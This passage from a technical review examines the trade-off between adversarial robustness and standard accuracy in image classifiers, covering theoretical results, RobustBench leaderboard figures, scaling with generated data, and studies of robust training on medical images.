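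Morris and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, which requires at least on the order of ε^(−1.5d) examples. For CIFAR-10 images, that number has almost 7,000 digits. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the real requirement may be far lower, but the theorem cannot show that.

Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier ones about simple models. The 2018 theorem covers every classifier, although they describe it as one about linear classifiers. The two results are still compatible, because the task constructed for the 2018 theorem has a strong feature that takes only two values, so its data have no continuous density.

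### A loss that remains with unlimited data

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives exact conditions under which increasing robustness lowers accuracy. The conditions apply to transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. Each model receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies one more example without changing its weights. In every task, the inputs for each label follow a multi-dimensional bell curve.

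Theorem E.1 assumes unlimited training tasks, unlimited examples per task, and enough layers. It also assumes that the adversary's ℓ2 budget is too small to cancel the average difference between the labels completely. Under these conditions, the adversarially trained transformer loses standard accuracy if and only if the budget is above zero and a number r is at least 2. When the features are uncorrelated, r is the number of different variances among the features that help predict the label.

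The reason lies in how the best classifier weights its features. With uncorrelated features, the most accurate classifier gives each one the weight

mean / variance,

where the mean is the feature's average when the label is +1. The most robust classifier uses

mean / (variance + τ),

where τ is zero without an adversary and grows with the budget. If all variances are equal, τ shrinks every weight by the same factor, and no prediction changes. If they differ, τ takes most weight from the features with the least noise.

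Suppose feature A has mean 2 and variance 1, and feature B has mean 0.3 and variance 0.01. B is the better predictor on ordinary data, because its mean is three standard deviations from zero and A's is only two. But an adversary with a budget of 1 can easily reverse B's sign. For that budget, τ is about 0.91.

| Classifier | Weight on A | Weight on B | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
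| Most accurate | 2 | 30 | 99.98% | below 0.001% |
| Most robust | 1.04 | 0.32 | 98.2% | 85.2% |

The robust classifier's standard accuracy is almost two points below that of the most accurate classifier. No amount of data would close this gap, because the robust classifier already has the highest possible robust accuracy. Ordinary training finds the most accurate classifier, which has almost no robustness. Tsipras and colleagues described the same mechanism, but here it occurs in a broader family of distributions and does not depend on their assumption that the strong feature is sometimes wrong by design.

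Useful features in real data rarely have exactly the same variance, so some loss is normal within this family. But the theorem shows only that the loss is above zero, and it may be tiny. This agrees with the geometric result, which limits how far the boundary can move when the budget is small.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention to tell pairs of image classes apart. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, another set of photographs, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop smaller than the standard deviation across the five runs. Because these experiments used finite data, they don't show whether the distribution imposes the losses or more examples would remove them.

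The same paper shows that a shortage of data can also matter within this family. When the adversary can cancel nearly all of the average difference between the labels, ordinary prediction needs one example to come within a fixed margin of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number of examples that grows as √d. The same problem can therefore have one loss that more data would reduce and another that would remain.

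### Four meanings of "inherent"

The disagreement is partly about terminology, because each group of results concerns a different source of the trade-off. For photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, the most direct evidence is for a loss of accuracy caused by limited data, since adding data has reduced it. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining loss comes from the data distribution itself.

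| Where the conflict lies | Supporting results | What would remove it | Evidence on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Tsipras and colleagues; Kumano | Only a smaller budget or a different task | Non-robust features predict labels, but nobody has shown that robust ones cannot replace them |
| Training sample | Raghunathan and colleagues; Schmidt and colleagues, for robust accuracy only | More data, labelled or unlabelled | Unlabelled images cut the loss on CIFAR-10 from 7.9 to 4.6 points |
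| Model class | Nakkiran | A more flexible model, if training can use it | Weak, since deep networks can fit even random labels |
| Definition of robustness | Tramèr and colleagues; *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* | A smaller budget, or a definition that follows the correct label | Unlikely to explain much at 8/255, where people still see the same object |

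## How much of the lost accuracy can be recovered

On CIFAR-10, robust networks now come close to ordinary ones in standard accuracy. On 2 April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for a budget of 8/255 had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04% on the same list. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the top network, which no other entry had overtaken in about two years. Better networks may exist, because RobustBench relies on researchers to submit their models.

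The size of the remaining gap depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. RobustBench lists one with 94.78% standard accuracy, only 1.1 points above the top robust entry. But that network is much smaller than the robust one and was trained without generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, which makes the gap about 6 points.

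For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. In May 2026, the top ImageNet entry on *RobustBench*, a leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, was a large transformer called Swin-L, with 78.62% standard and 59.68% robust accuracy. Robust training does lower standard accuracy when networks of the same design are compared. The leaderboard doesn't show this loss because its only ordinarily trained ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, a different design, with 76.52% standard accuracy. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of a transformer called XCiT both ordinarily and robustly. The table combines its results for ordinary training with the RobustBench figures for the robust versions.

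| Network | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Loss in points | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 64.02% | 12.5 | 34.96% |
| XCiT-S12 | 80.36% | 72.34% | 8.0 | 41.78% |
| XCiT-M12 | 81.71% | 74.04% | 7.7 | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12 | 82.65% | 73.76% | 8.9 | 47.60% |

RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, so differences of less than a point mean little, but the losses in the table are far larger. The ordinary XCiT-L12 is 4 points more accurate than the top robust entry, so the gap between that entry and the best ordinary models is at least 4 points.

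The gap in standard accuracy can close when the adversary is weaker. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, the top entry has 84.97% robust accuracy and 95.54% standard accuracy, which is higher than the listed ordinary network's standard accuracy.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

With the network, data and training method fixed, varying a setting such as the TRADES weight produces a curve of standard accuracy against robust accuracy. Moving along this curve recovers standard accuracy only by reducing robustness.

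*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an exchange, using ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training gave 82.92% standard and 46.74% robust accuracy. TRADES gave 79.67% and 47.62%, a gain of 0.9 points in robust accuracy and a loss of 3.3 points in standard accuracy.

A method shifts the curve when it raises one accuracy without lowering the other. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) changed only the training recipe for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Standard accuracy rose from 62.34% to 69.10%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 28.81% to 34.62%. Swin-B started higher, at 73.33% and 37.91%, and the same changes raised its accuracies by only 1.0 and 0.7 points. A large shift may therefore be mostly due to a starting recipe that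 suited the network badly.

### More images, real and generated

Additional training images have shifted the curve furthest. The leaderboard has several entries for one large network, WideResNet-70-16, all at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images from outside the dataset | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
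| 100 million generated (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The top two rows come from the same 2020 paper and give the cleanest comparison. The extra real images raised standard accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points. Such images usually come without labels, but robust self-training can supply the labels. The other rows come from papers that also changed other parts of the training, so the extra images may not account for all of the gains.

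The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures that resemble their training data. RobustBench does not count these images as extra data, since the generators are trained on CIFAR-10 itself. It is a little surprising that they help, because they contain no new observations of cats or ships. The original 50,000 images may have held more information about a robust classifier than adversarial training could extract from them directly. If so, a weakness in the training caused part of the loss that had seemed to come from a shortage of data.

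The quality of the generator matters at least as much as the number of images. In the table, training on 50 million images from a newer generator goes with 4.5 points higher standard accuracy than training on 100 million from an older one. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the effect of quality directly by comparing images from one generator, stopped after 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps, with images from two others. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. It ranged from 35.54 for the crudest images to 1.65 for the best. Better images lowered the loss at every level of computation. Networks trained on the crudest images started to overfit sooner, so adding more of those images soon stopped helping.

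Generated images can even replace real ones in training if they are good enough. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network only on generated images, and it reached 93.27% standard accuracy on real test images and 71.7% robust accuracy.

### Larger networks and a possible ceiling

Larger networks also help. In the 2020 paper with the extra real images, replacing WideResNet-28-10 with the larger WideResNet-70-16 raised standard accuracy from 89.48% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%.

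Bartoldson and colleagues measured how size, data and image quality work together. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using the TRADES loss with a weight of 5. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but neither changes E. Poor image quality raises B and E. With good images, the formula recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate as the computing budget grows.

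By this standard, the previous record network was too large and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while standard accuracy fell from 93.25% to 93.11%. Their record network, which used more computation, beat the previous record network by 3.0 points in robust accuracy but only 0.4 points in standard accuracy. Scaling up at this level therefore mostly improves robustness. An engineer could presumably trade some of that robustness for standard accuracy by lowering the TRADES weight, although masking is more common at low weights.

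The fitted formula also implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network.

The ceiling is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, and it depends on the formula used. For one set of images, a simpler formula with no constant term predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 0.56 that the formula with E gives as the lowest possible loss. The two formulas cannot both be right, and the experiments stop long before their predictions would clearly differ.

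Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence in how people see the attacked images. Under AutoAttack, the record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 630 it also got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice.

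People usually still see the same object after a change of 8/255, but an attack on a very robust network has to alter the visible content, and in a 32 × 32 picture that can be enough to make a horse look like something else. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also create such images, so robust networks may be learning from some images whose labels are no longer correct.

Three colleagues are a small sample, so the agreement with the ceiling may be partly luck. The team also mislabelled at least a tenth of the unmodified versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. Another network would also have produced different attacked images.

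### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

Another approach is to average the output probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one. This works if the robust network's confidence is high when it classifies an attacked image correctly and low when it misclassifies an ordinary one.

Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. An adversary makes the ordinary network give a wrong label a probability of 1, but the robust network still gives the correct label 0.85 and that wrong label 0.10. The combined score is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 for the correct label and 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46 for the wrong one, so the prediction is still correct. With these weights, it stays correct whenever the robust network gives the correct label a lead of more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, over every other label. On an unmodified image, the robust network may give a wrong label 0.5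 and the correct one 0.3. If the ordinary network gives the correct label 0.98, the combination gets the image right.

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, transforms the networks' scores before mixing them and needs no further training. The table compares it with single robust networks of the type it uses. Each cell shows standard / robust accuracy. The single-network figure for CIFAR-100 comes from the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list in April 2026.

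| Dataset and budget | Single robust network | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% / 42.66% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100 the combination gained 7.9 points of standard accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy, a far better trade than the roughly one-for-one rate in the upper part of the TRADES sweep. On the other two datasets it gained between 2 and 2.5 points of standard accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost. The combination requires running two large networks on every input.

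*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids that drawback by averaging weights instead of predictions. One copy of a network trains on ordinary images and another on attacked ones. After every step, a third set of weights moves 0.1% of the way towards a mixture of the two. Later in training, both copies periodically restart from this average, which keeps them similar enough for averaging to work. Only the averaged network is deployed. The paper proves that the average has an advantage if the separate copies are well trained, and it claims a milder trade-off than earlier methods.

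### Robust Alignment

In April 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues proposed a method that changes how adversarial training treats images near the decision boundary. They picked out the correctly classified training images whose predicted class could be changed by a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or removing the attack on these images barely changed the final robust accuracy, while doing the same to all the other images lowered it considerably. Attacking the near-boundary images at full strength therefore seems to reduce standard accuracy while adding little robustness.

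Their method, RAAT, uses a smaller, fixed budget for those images. It also makes two altered copies of an image (by cropping or flipping, for instance), attacks both and blends the results. A penalty applies when the network's prediction on the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked copies. If the network gives "cat" 90% on one unattacked copy and 70% on the other, it should give "cat" 80% on an even blend of the attacked copies. The idea is that the network's confidence should respond smoothly to a perturbation, as long as the final label stays the same.

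The results below are standard / robust accuracy for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains a model to make consistent predictions on two attacked copies of an image.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
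| Tiny ImageNet | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |

RAAT beats ordinary adversarial training in both standard and robust accuracy on all three datasets, so it does improve the trade-off. The gains are small, at most 2.0 points in standard accuracy and 1.2 points in robust accuracy. Its lead over Cons-AT is never more than 0.3 points, about the size of the spread between runs. With the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, RAAT's gain in standard accuracy over ordinary adversarial training shrinks to 0.05 points.

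Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their changes to a stronger recent method, ReBAT, using a variant of ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. RobustBench lists the same type of network, trained with 100 million generated images in 2021, at 87.35% standard and 58.50% robust accuracy. On this evidence, changing the loss improves both accuracies much less than adding a large number of generated training images.

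### Sparse fine-tuning

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, October 2026) starts from networks already trained for ordinary classification on ImageNet. Its method, SAFT, first runs one pass of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients on attacked images. It then continues the adversarial training but updates only the top 5% of the weights it searched, leaving all others at their original values.

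Leaving most of the network unchanged mostly did not preserve its standard accuracy. These are the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255, again as standard / robust accuracy.

| Network | Before adversarial training | Updating all weights | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 96.26% / 0% | 85.04% / 41.16% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S | 94.49% / 0% | 83.09% / 40.53% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B | 87.26% / 0% | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.37% / 33.20% |

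On ViT-B, SAFT gained half a point of robust accuracy but lost 2.5 points of standard accuracy, a poor exchange that did not improve the underlying trade-off. On the other two networks, it was worse on both measures. It did better on ViT-B with the TRADES loss, reaching 87.00% standard accuracy and 41.04% robust accuracy, compared with 86.24% and 41.38% for updating all parameters. According to the paper, the method does not eliminate the trade-off.

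SAFT does much better against LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a large network with limited resources, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On ViT-B, LoRA reached 79.51% and 38.63%, about 3 points below SAFT on each measure. Compared with updating all weights, SAFT cut peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB but saved no time, because every step still computes all the gradients. SAFT is useful when memory is limited, but it recovers accuracy only relative to LoRA.

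### What the gains cost, and why small medical datasets may miss them

Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ operations with about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs. At the same speed, the 10²¹ operations behind the record network would take only about four weeks on a single GPU. But an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for medical classifiers, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. If computation grew in proportion, one training run would take more than three and a half years of GPU time, not counting tuning or the generation of 300 million images.

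The shortage of data is probably the harder limit. The CIFAR-10 generators learned from 5,000 real examples of each class. A hospital may have only 200 examples of a rare disease, and a generator trained on so few could copy them, or produce plausible scans that lack the sign the diagnosis depends on. Checking generated tumours also takes a specialist, whereas anyone can spot a bad image of a ship. The experiments on image quality suggest that large numbers of images would not make up for poor quality.

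Hospitals often have archives of unlabelled scans, which makes self-training more promising. But a good ordinary network has to label them first. If that network is right 80% of the time, the robust network trains on wrong labels for one in five of the added scans. The scans also have to resemble those the model will be used on.

Most medical teams would instead fine-tune a network already trained on everyday photographs. The SAFT experiments give some idea of what to expect. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images, ViT-B started with 96.26% standard accuracy but lost 11 points in full adversarial fine-tuning. Ordinary pretraining did not replace the millions of extra images used for the leaderboard results.

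## What robust training costs and gains on medical images

Whether a hospital should accept lower standard accuracy in exchange for robustness depends on how its images may change. Someone could alter an image to obtain a particular diagnosis, but images also vary between hospitals without any tampering.

### Attackers with a motive and access

Finlayson and colleagues warned in 2019 that adversarial attacks threaten medical machine learning. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) describes how such attacks could be used for fraud. A healthcare provider could alter scans so that an insurer's model approves payment for treatment the patient doesn't need. A company could alter images from a clinical trial to make its drug look effective to a regulator. These attackers would work inside the healthcare system and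 could change the images without breaking in. Outsiders may have access too, since a 2020 investigation found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers.

These facts show motive and opportunity, but they are not evidence of actual adversarial attacks. Bortsova and colleagues cite an estimate that health systems lose 6.19% of their spending to fraud and error, but that figure includes every kind of fraud as well as honest mistakes. Fraudsters could also use simpler methods, such as submitting another patient's scan or adding a tumour with an image generator. Robust training would not stop either method, because the submitted image really does show the disease. Bortsova and colleagues considered adversarial noise the likelier threat partly because realistic edits were hard to make in 2021, but image generators have improved since then.

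Bortsova and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker can do without seeing the model's weights or submitting images to it. Such an attacker must develop the perturbations on a surrogate, a separate network trained for the same task. The three tasks were detecting diabetic eye disease in 88,702 photographs of the retina, 14 conditions in 112,120 chest X-rays, and cancer in 327,680 image patches from lymph nodes. The attacks used FGSM and 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of about 2.5/255 on the usual scale, the largest at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image.

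The results are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All networks in this table started from random weights.

| Attacker's surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
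| Same design, same training images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same training images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different training images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

An attacker who knows neither the model's design nor its training images does a quarter to a half as much damage as one who knows both. The attacker's substitute images still came from the same collection as the training images, so an attacker with scans from another hospital might do even less damage.

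Pretraining on ImageNet can remove much of this protection. When the target and surrogate models both started from ImageNet weights and shared a design and training images, the AUC on retina photographs fell from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one. The attack also cut the AUC of a pretrained retina model from 0.88 to 0.13 when the model had learned from only about 3,900 images and the attacker had none of them. A small hospital that fine-tunes a public network may therefore be exposed even if it keeps its data private. The effect was much weaker for chest X-rays and lymph nodes, where pretraining had improved the models less or not at all.

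Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers disclose less about a model's design and consider customised architectures instead of standard ones, but only in addition to explicit defences and only if this doesn't lower performance much. An unusual component helps by making the attacker's surrogate model less like the target. It doesn't make the target more stable, so it offers little protection against someone who has a copy of the model. The experiments also leave out attackers who can submit images and watch the output, as a dishonest clinic that uses the software every day could.

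### Variation between scanners and sites

Developers rarely test a model on images from another hospital. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 516 studies of diagnostic image analysis, fewer than 6% of which included external validation. Most published accuracies therefore don't measure performance at a new site.

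Simulated corruptions are a cheaper substitute. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, whose results on blurred tissue images appeared earlier, measure what they call probabilistic robustness. For an image x with the correct label y, it is

Pr( prediction at x + δ is y ),

where δ is a random perturbation from a chosen distribution, such as different amounts of blur. If one in a hundred of these perturbations causes an error, the image has a probabilistic robustness of 99%, but it counts as a failure in robust accuracy. The average over random changes is more relevant to a hospital with no attacker. It is only as realistic as the chosen distribution, however, and a simulated blur need not match what a particular scanner produces.

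ResNet-18 classified about 91% of the clean tissue images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 62.84% under one kind of brightness change and 76.83% under another. Brightness can easily change by accident, so a loss of this size would matter in practice.

### Five medical tasks at low resolution

The most direct evidence on the trade-off in medicine comes from *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues compared ordinary and robust training on five tasks from MedMNIST, a benchmark collection of small medical images. The tasks cover colorectal tissue (PathMNIST), pneumonia in chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), organs in CT slices (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

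Mouton and colleagues shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels and trained a wide residual network, WRN-16-8, without pretraining. The robust versions used TRADES with a weight of 5, ten-step PGD and a budget of 4/255. They used the same modern training techniques for the standard and robust versions and tuned each separately, which makes the comparison fairer than one in which only the new method is carefully tuned.

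They then tested the networks on clean images, on images with simulated corruptions such as noise, blur and contrast changes, and on images perturbed by AutoAttack at 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers within each class averaged over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Task and training | Clean images | Corrupted images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
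| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% | about 0% |
| PathMNIST, robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% | about 0% |
| OctMNIST, robust | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Robust training lowered accuracy on clean images by 12.5 points for tissue and 10.3 points for retinal scans, but raised it on corrupted images by 20.9 and 33.2 points, respectively. Across all five tasks, the loss on clean images ranged from about 2 to 12 points, and on most tasks the gain on corrupted images was between 8 and 33 points. Whether the robustly trained network makes fewer mistakes overall than the standard one therefore depends on what share of a hospital's images are degraded.

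The gain under corruption is large partly because the ordinary networks did so badly. OctMNIST has four classes, so 27.72% is barely better than guessing. The robust network's balanced accuracy on corrupted tissue images was still below 50%, which is also too low for a hospital to rely on.

The robust networks for the other three tasks had similar results. The pneumonia network reached 83.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.85% under AutoAttack. The figures were 73.71% and 67.88% for CT organs, and 74.75% and 64.79% for breast ultrasound. Doubling the perturbation budget used in training to 8/255 lowered accuracy on clean images slightly further.

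### What non-robust features contribute

Mouton and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which a network trains only on images that have been perturbed toward a target class and labelled as that class. A network trained this way reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on unperturbed tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. All five networks scored well above chance. Patterns that a perturbation of 4/255 can reverse therefore carry diagnostic information in these datasets.

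On corrupted images, the performance of most of these networks fell to just above chance. Mouton and colleagues believe that ordinary networks fail under corruption because they rely on the same fragile patterns. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because adversarial training changes more than a network's use of such patterns.

On PneumoniaMNIST, the exception, the network trained only on non-robust features performed well even on corrupted images, and the robust network did not perform best on them. A feature that an adversary can reverse may still be useful under noise and blur, because random changes rarely push every pixel in the harmful direction. Robustness to attacks may therefore help little against the changes in image quality that a hospital expects.

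The study has several limitations, which its authors acknowledge. They corrupted images artificially and used none from other hospitals. They tested one type of convolutional network on small two-dimensional images, and only for classification. They also did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have given much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

### Contrast changes and data augmentation

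Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested that last possibility with changes in contrast. They compared seven training methods on 6,432 chest X-rays and 9,173 mammograms, and most of those methods on 3,119 ultrasound frames from 195 videos. Their own method, RTDA, trains the network to classify attacked images correctly. It also penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image, a copy with altered contrast and an attacked copy.

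On the X-rays, adversarial training alone left the network sensitive to higher contrast. Methods that included altered contrast in training made it less sensitive, and two that used no attacks made it least sensitive. Someone concerned about scanner settings but not attackers could therefore start with augmentation. However, the comparison favours augmentation because the test used the same type of change as the training, and real scanners differ in more than contrast.

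The same study reports that robust training does not always reduce standard accuracy. Every method that trained on attacked X-rays kept its accuracy on clean ones, and RTDA also lost none on clean mammograms. On clean ultrasound images, both RTDA and plain adversarial training lost some accuracy. Under the strongest attack tested on ultrasound, RTDA kept an accuracy above 70%, while an earlier method that also combined augmentation with attacks dropped to around 30%. The researchers measured accuracy under attack with 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

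The training budgets were also small, at 2 for X-rays, 0.15 for mammograms and 0.3 for ultrasound. The description of the method suggests that these are ℓ2 lengths. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.15 spread evenly over a mammogram of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels changes each pixel by only 0.04/255. The corresponding figures are about 2.3/255 for the X-rays and 0.3/255 for ultrasound. A network trained against such tiny changes to mammograms has to give up few features, so one would expect a small loss of accuracy. More surprisingly, the mammogram model also resisted much larger attacks in testing.

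### A separate budget for each image

Ma and Liang (2020), in *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the loss of standard accuracy by giving each training image its own perturbation budget. After each pass through the data, the method attacks every image again. If the attack fails, the image's budget grows by a fixed step. If it succeeds, the new budget is halfway between the old one and the distance at which the prediction changed. Like RAAT, the method avoids pushing images far past the decision boundary, where training on them would harm standard accuracy most.

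The test used ResNet-18, 100-step PGD and 2,482 CT images, about half of which showed a COVID-19 infection. The table gives accuracy under different ℓ2 budgets. A budget of 5, spread evenly over one 224 × 224 channel with values from 0 to 1, is about 5.7/255 per pixel.

| Training | No attack | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.75% | 9.98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ma and Liang's method | 91.25% | 90.25% | 83.25% | 57.00% | 0% |
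| Adversarial training, budget 10 | 93.50% | 92.25% | 83.50% | 53.50% | 0% |
| TRADES | 97.25% | 12.75% | 11.00% | 19.75% | 48.75% |

Ma and Liang's method lost 4.5 points of standard accuracy and gained 83.25 points of robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 5. Adversarial training with the right fixed budget lost only 2.25 points of standard accuracy and was just as robust at that level. But adversarial training with fixed budgets of 20 and 30 had little robustness to small perturbations, so the main advantage of Ma and Liang's method may be that it needs less tuning.

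The test set had only 400 images, so the 4.5-point loss amounts to 18 more mistakes and the 2.25-point loss to nine. Ma and Liang chose the test images at random, so neighbouring slices from one patient may have ended up in both the training and test sets. That would make the task easier than diagnosing a new patient.

The network in the TRADES row has higher clean accuracy but isn't robust, since its accuracy falls to 12.75% at the smallest budget. The rise to 48.75% at a budget of 30 can't reflect real robustness, because a larger budget also allows every smaller perturbation. The attack must have missed damaging perturbations at the larger budgets. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of rise as a warning sign.

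Ma and Liang found clearer losses in segmentation, where a network outlines an organ instead of giving the image one label. They measured the Dice score, which compares the network's outline with an expert's and is 100 when the two match exactly. Robust training lowered the score on unmodified images, pooled over all the test images, from 92.46 to 85.34 for the heart, from 86.45 to 82.19 for the hippocampus and from 80.89 to 72.23 for the prostate. It raised the heart score on images attacked with a budget of 15 from 2.01 to 69.34. The heart and prostate figures are rough because those tests used scans from only three and five patients, respectively.

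### Plastic blocks and broken bones

Two more recent studies report no loss. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) studied a network that helps hospitals choose the radiation dose for CT scans. It predicts where a person would detect a faint object in an image and how confidently. The 30,000 images show a plastic block containing small cylinders, so the study involved no patients.

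Balli and colleagues found that adversarial training on a mix of clean and attacked images cut the success rate of a Carlini-Wagner attack on the network's confidence score from 52% to 7%. This attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The network's detection performance did not change significantly, as measured by a variant of AUC that also requires the network to find the object in the right place.

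The robustness result is less convincing than it looks. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so it should nearly always succeed against an undefended network if given enough steps. Its 52% success rate suggests that it was working poorly even before robust training, perhaps because the researchers had to convert the network's single output into four artificial class scores. The fall to 7% could then mean that the attack became even worse at finding damaging perturbations that still existed. The only other attack tested, one-step FGSM, still succeeded about 60% of the time against the robustly trained network at a budget of 0.1. A test with AutoAttack or an attack adapted to the network's output would be more informative.

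Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, took five robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench and retrained only the last layer of each to detect fractures in X-rays. Their standard accuracy ranged from 97.63% to 99.21%, and their accuracy under a PGD attack at 4/255 ranged from 69.37% to 86.96%. An ordinary network retrained the same way had 93.48% standard accuracy and 0% under the attack.

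Here the robust networks were more accurate even without an attack, but the networks also differed in design, so this advantage can't be attributed to robust training alone. Freezing all the other layers may also have held the ordinary network back, since full fine-tuning could have adapted its features to X-rays. Najafi and colleagues also found that the image regions that influenced the robust networks' predictions more closely matched the areas a specialist had marked as relevant. Such agreement could help a doctor spot a doubtful prediction, although it doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct.

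### Cancer images

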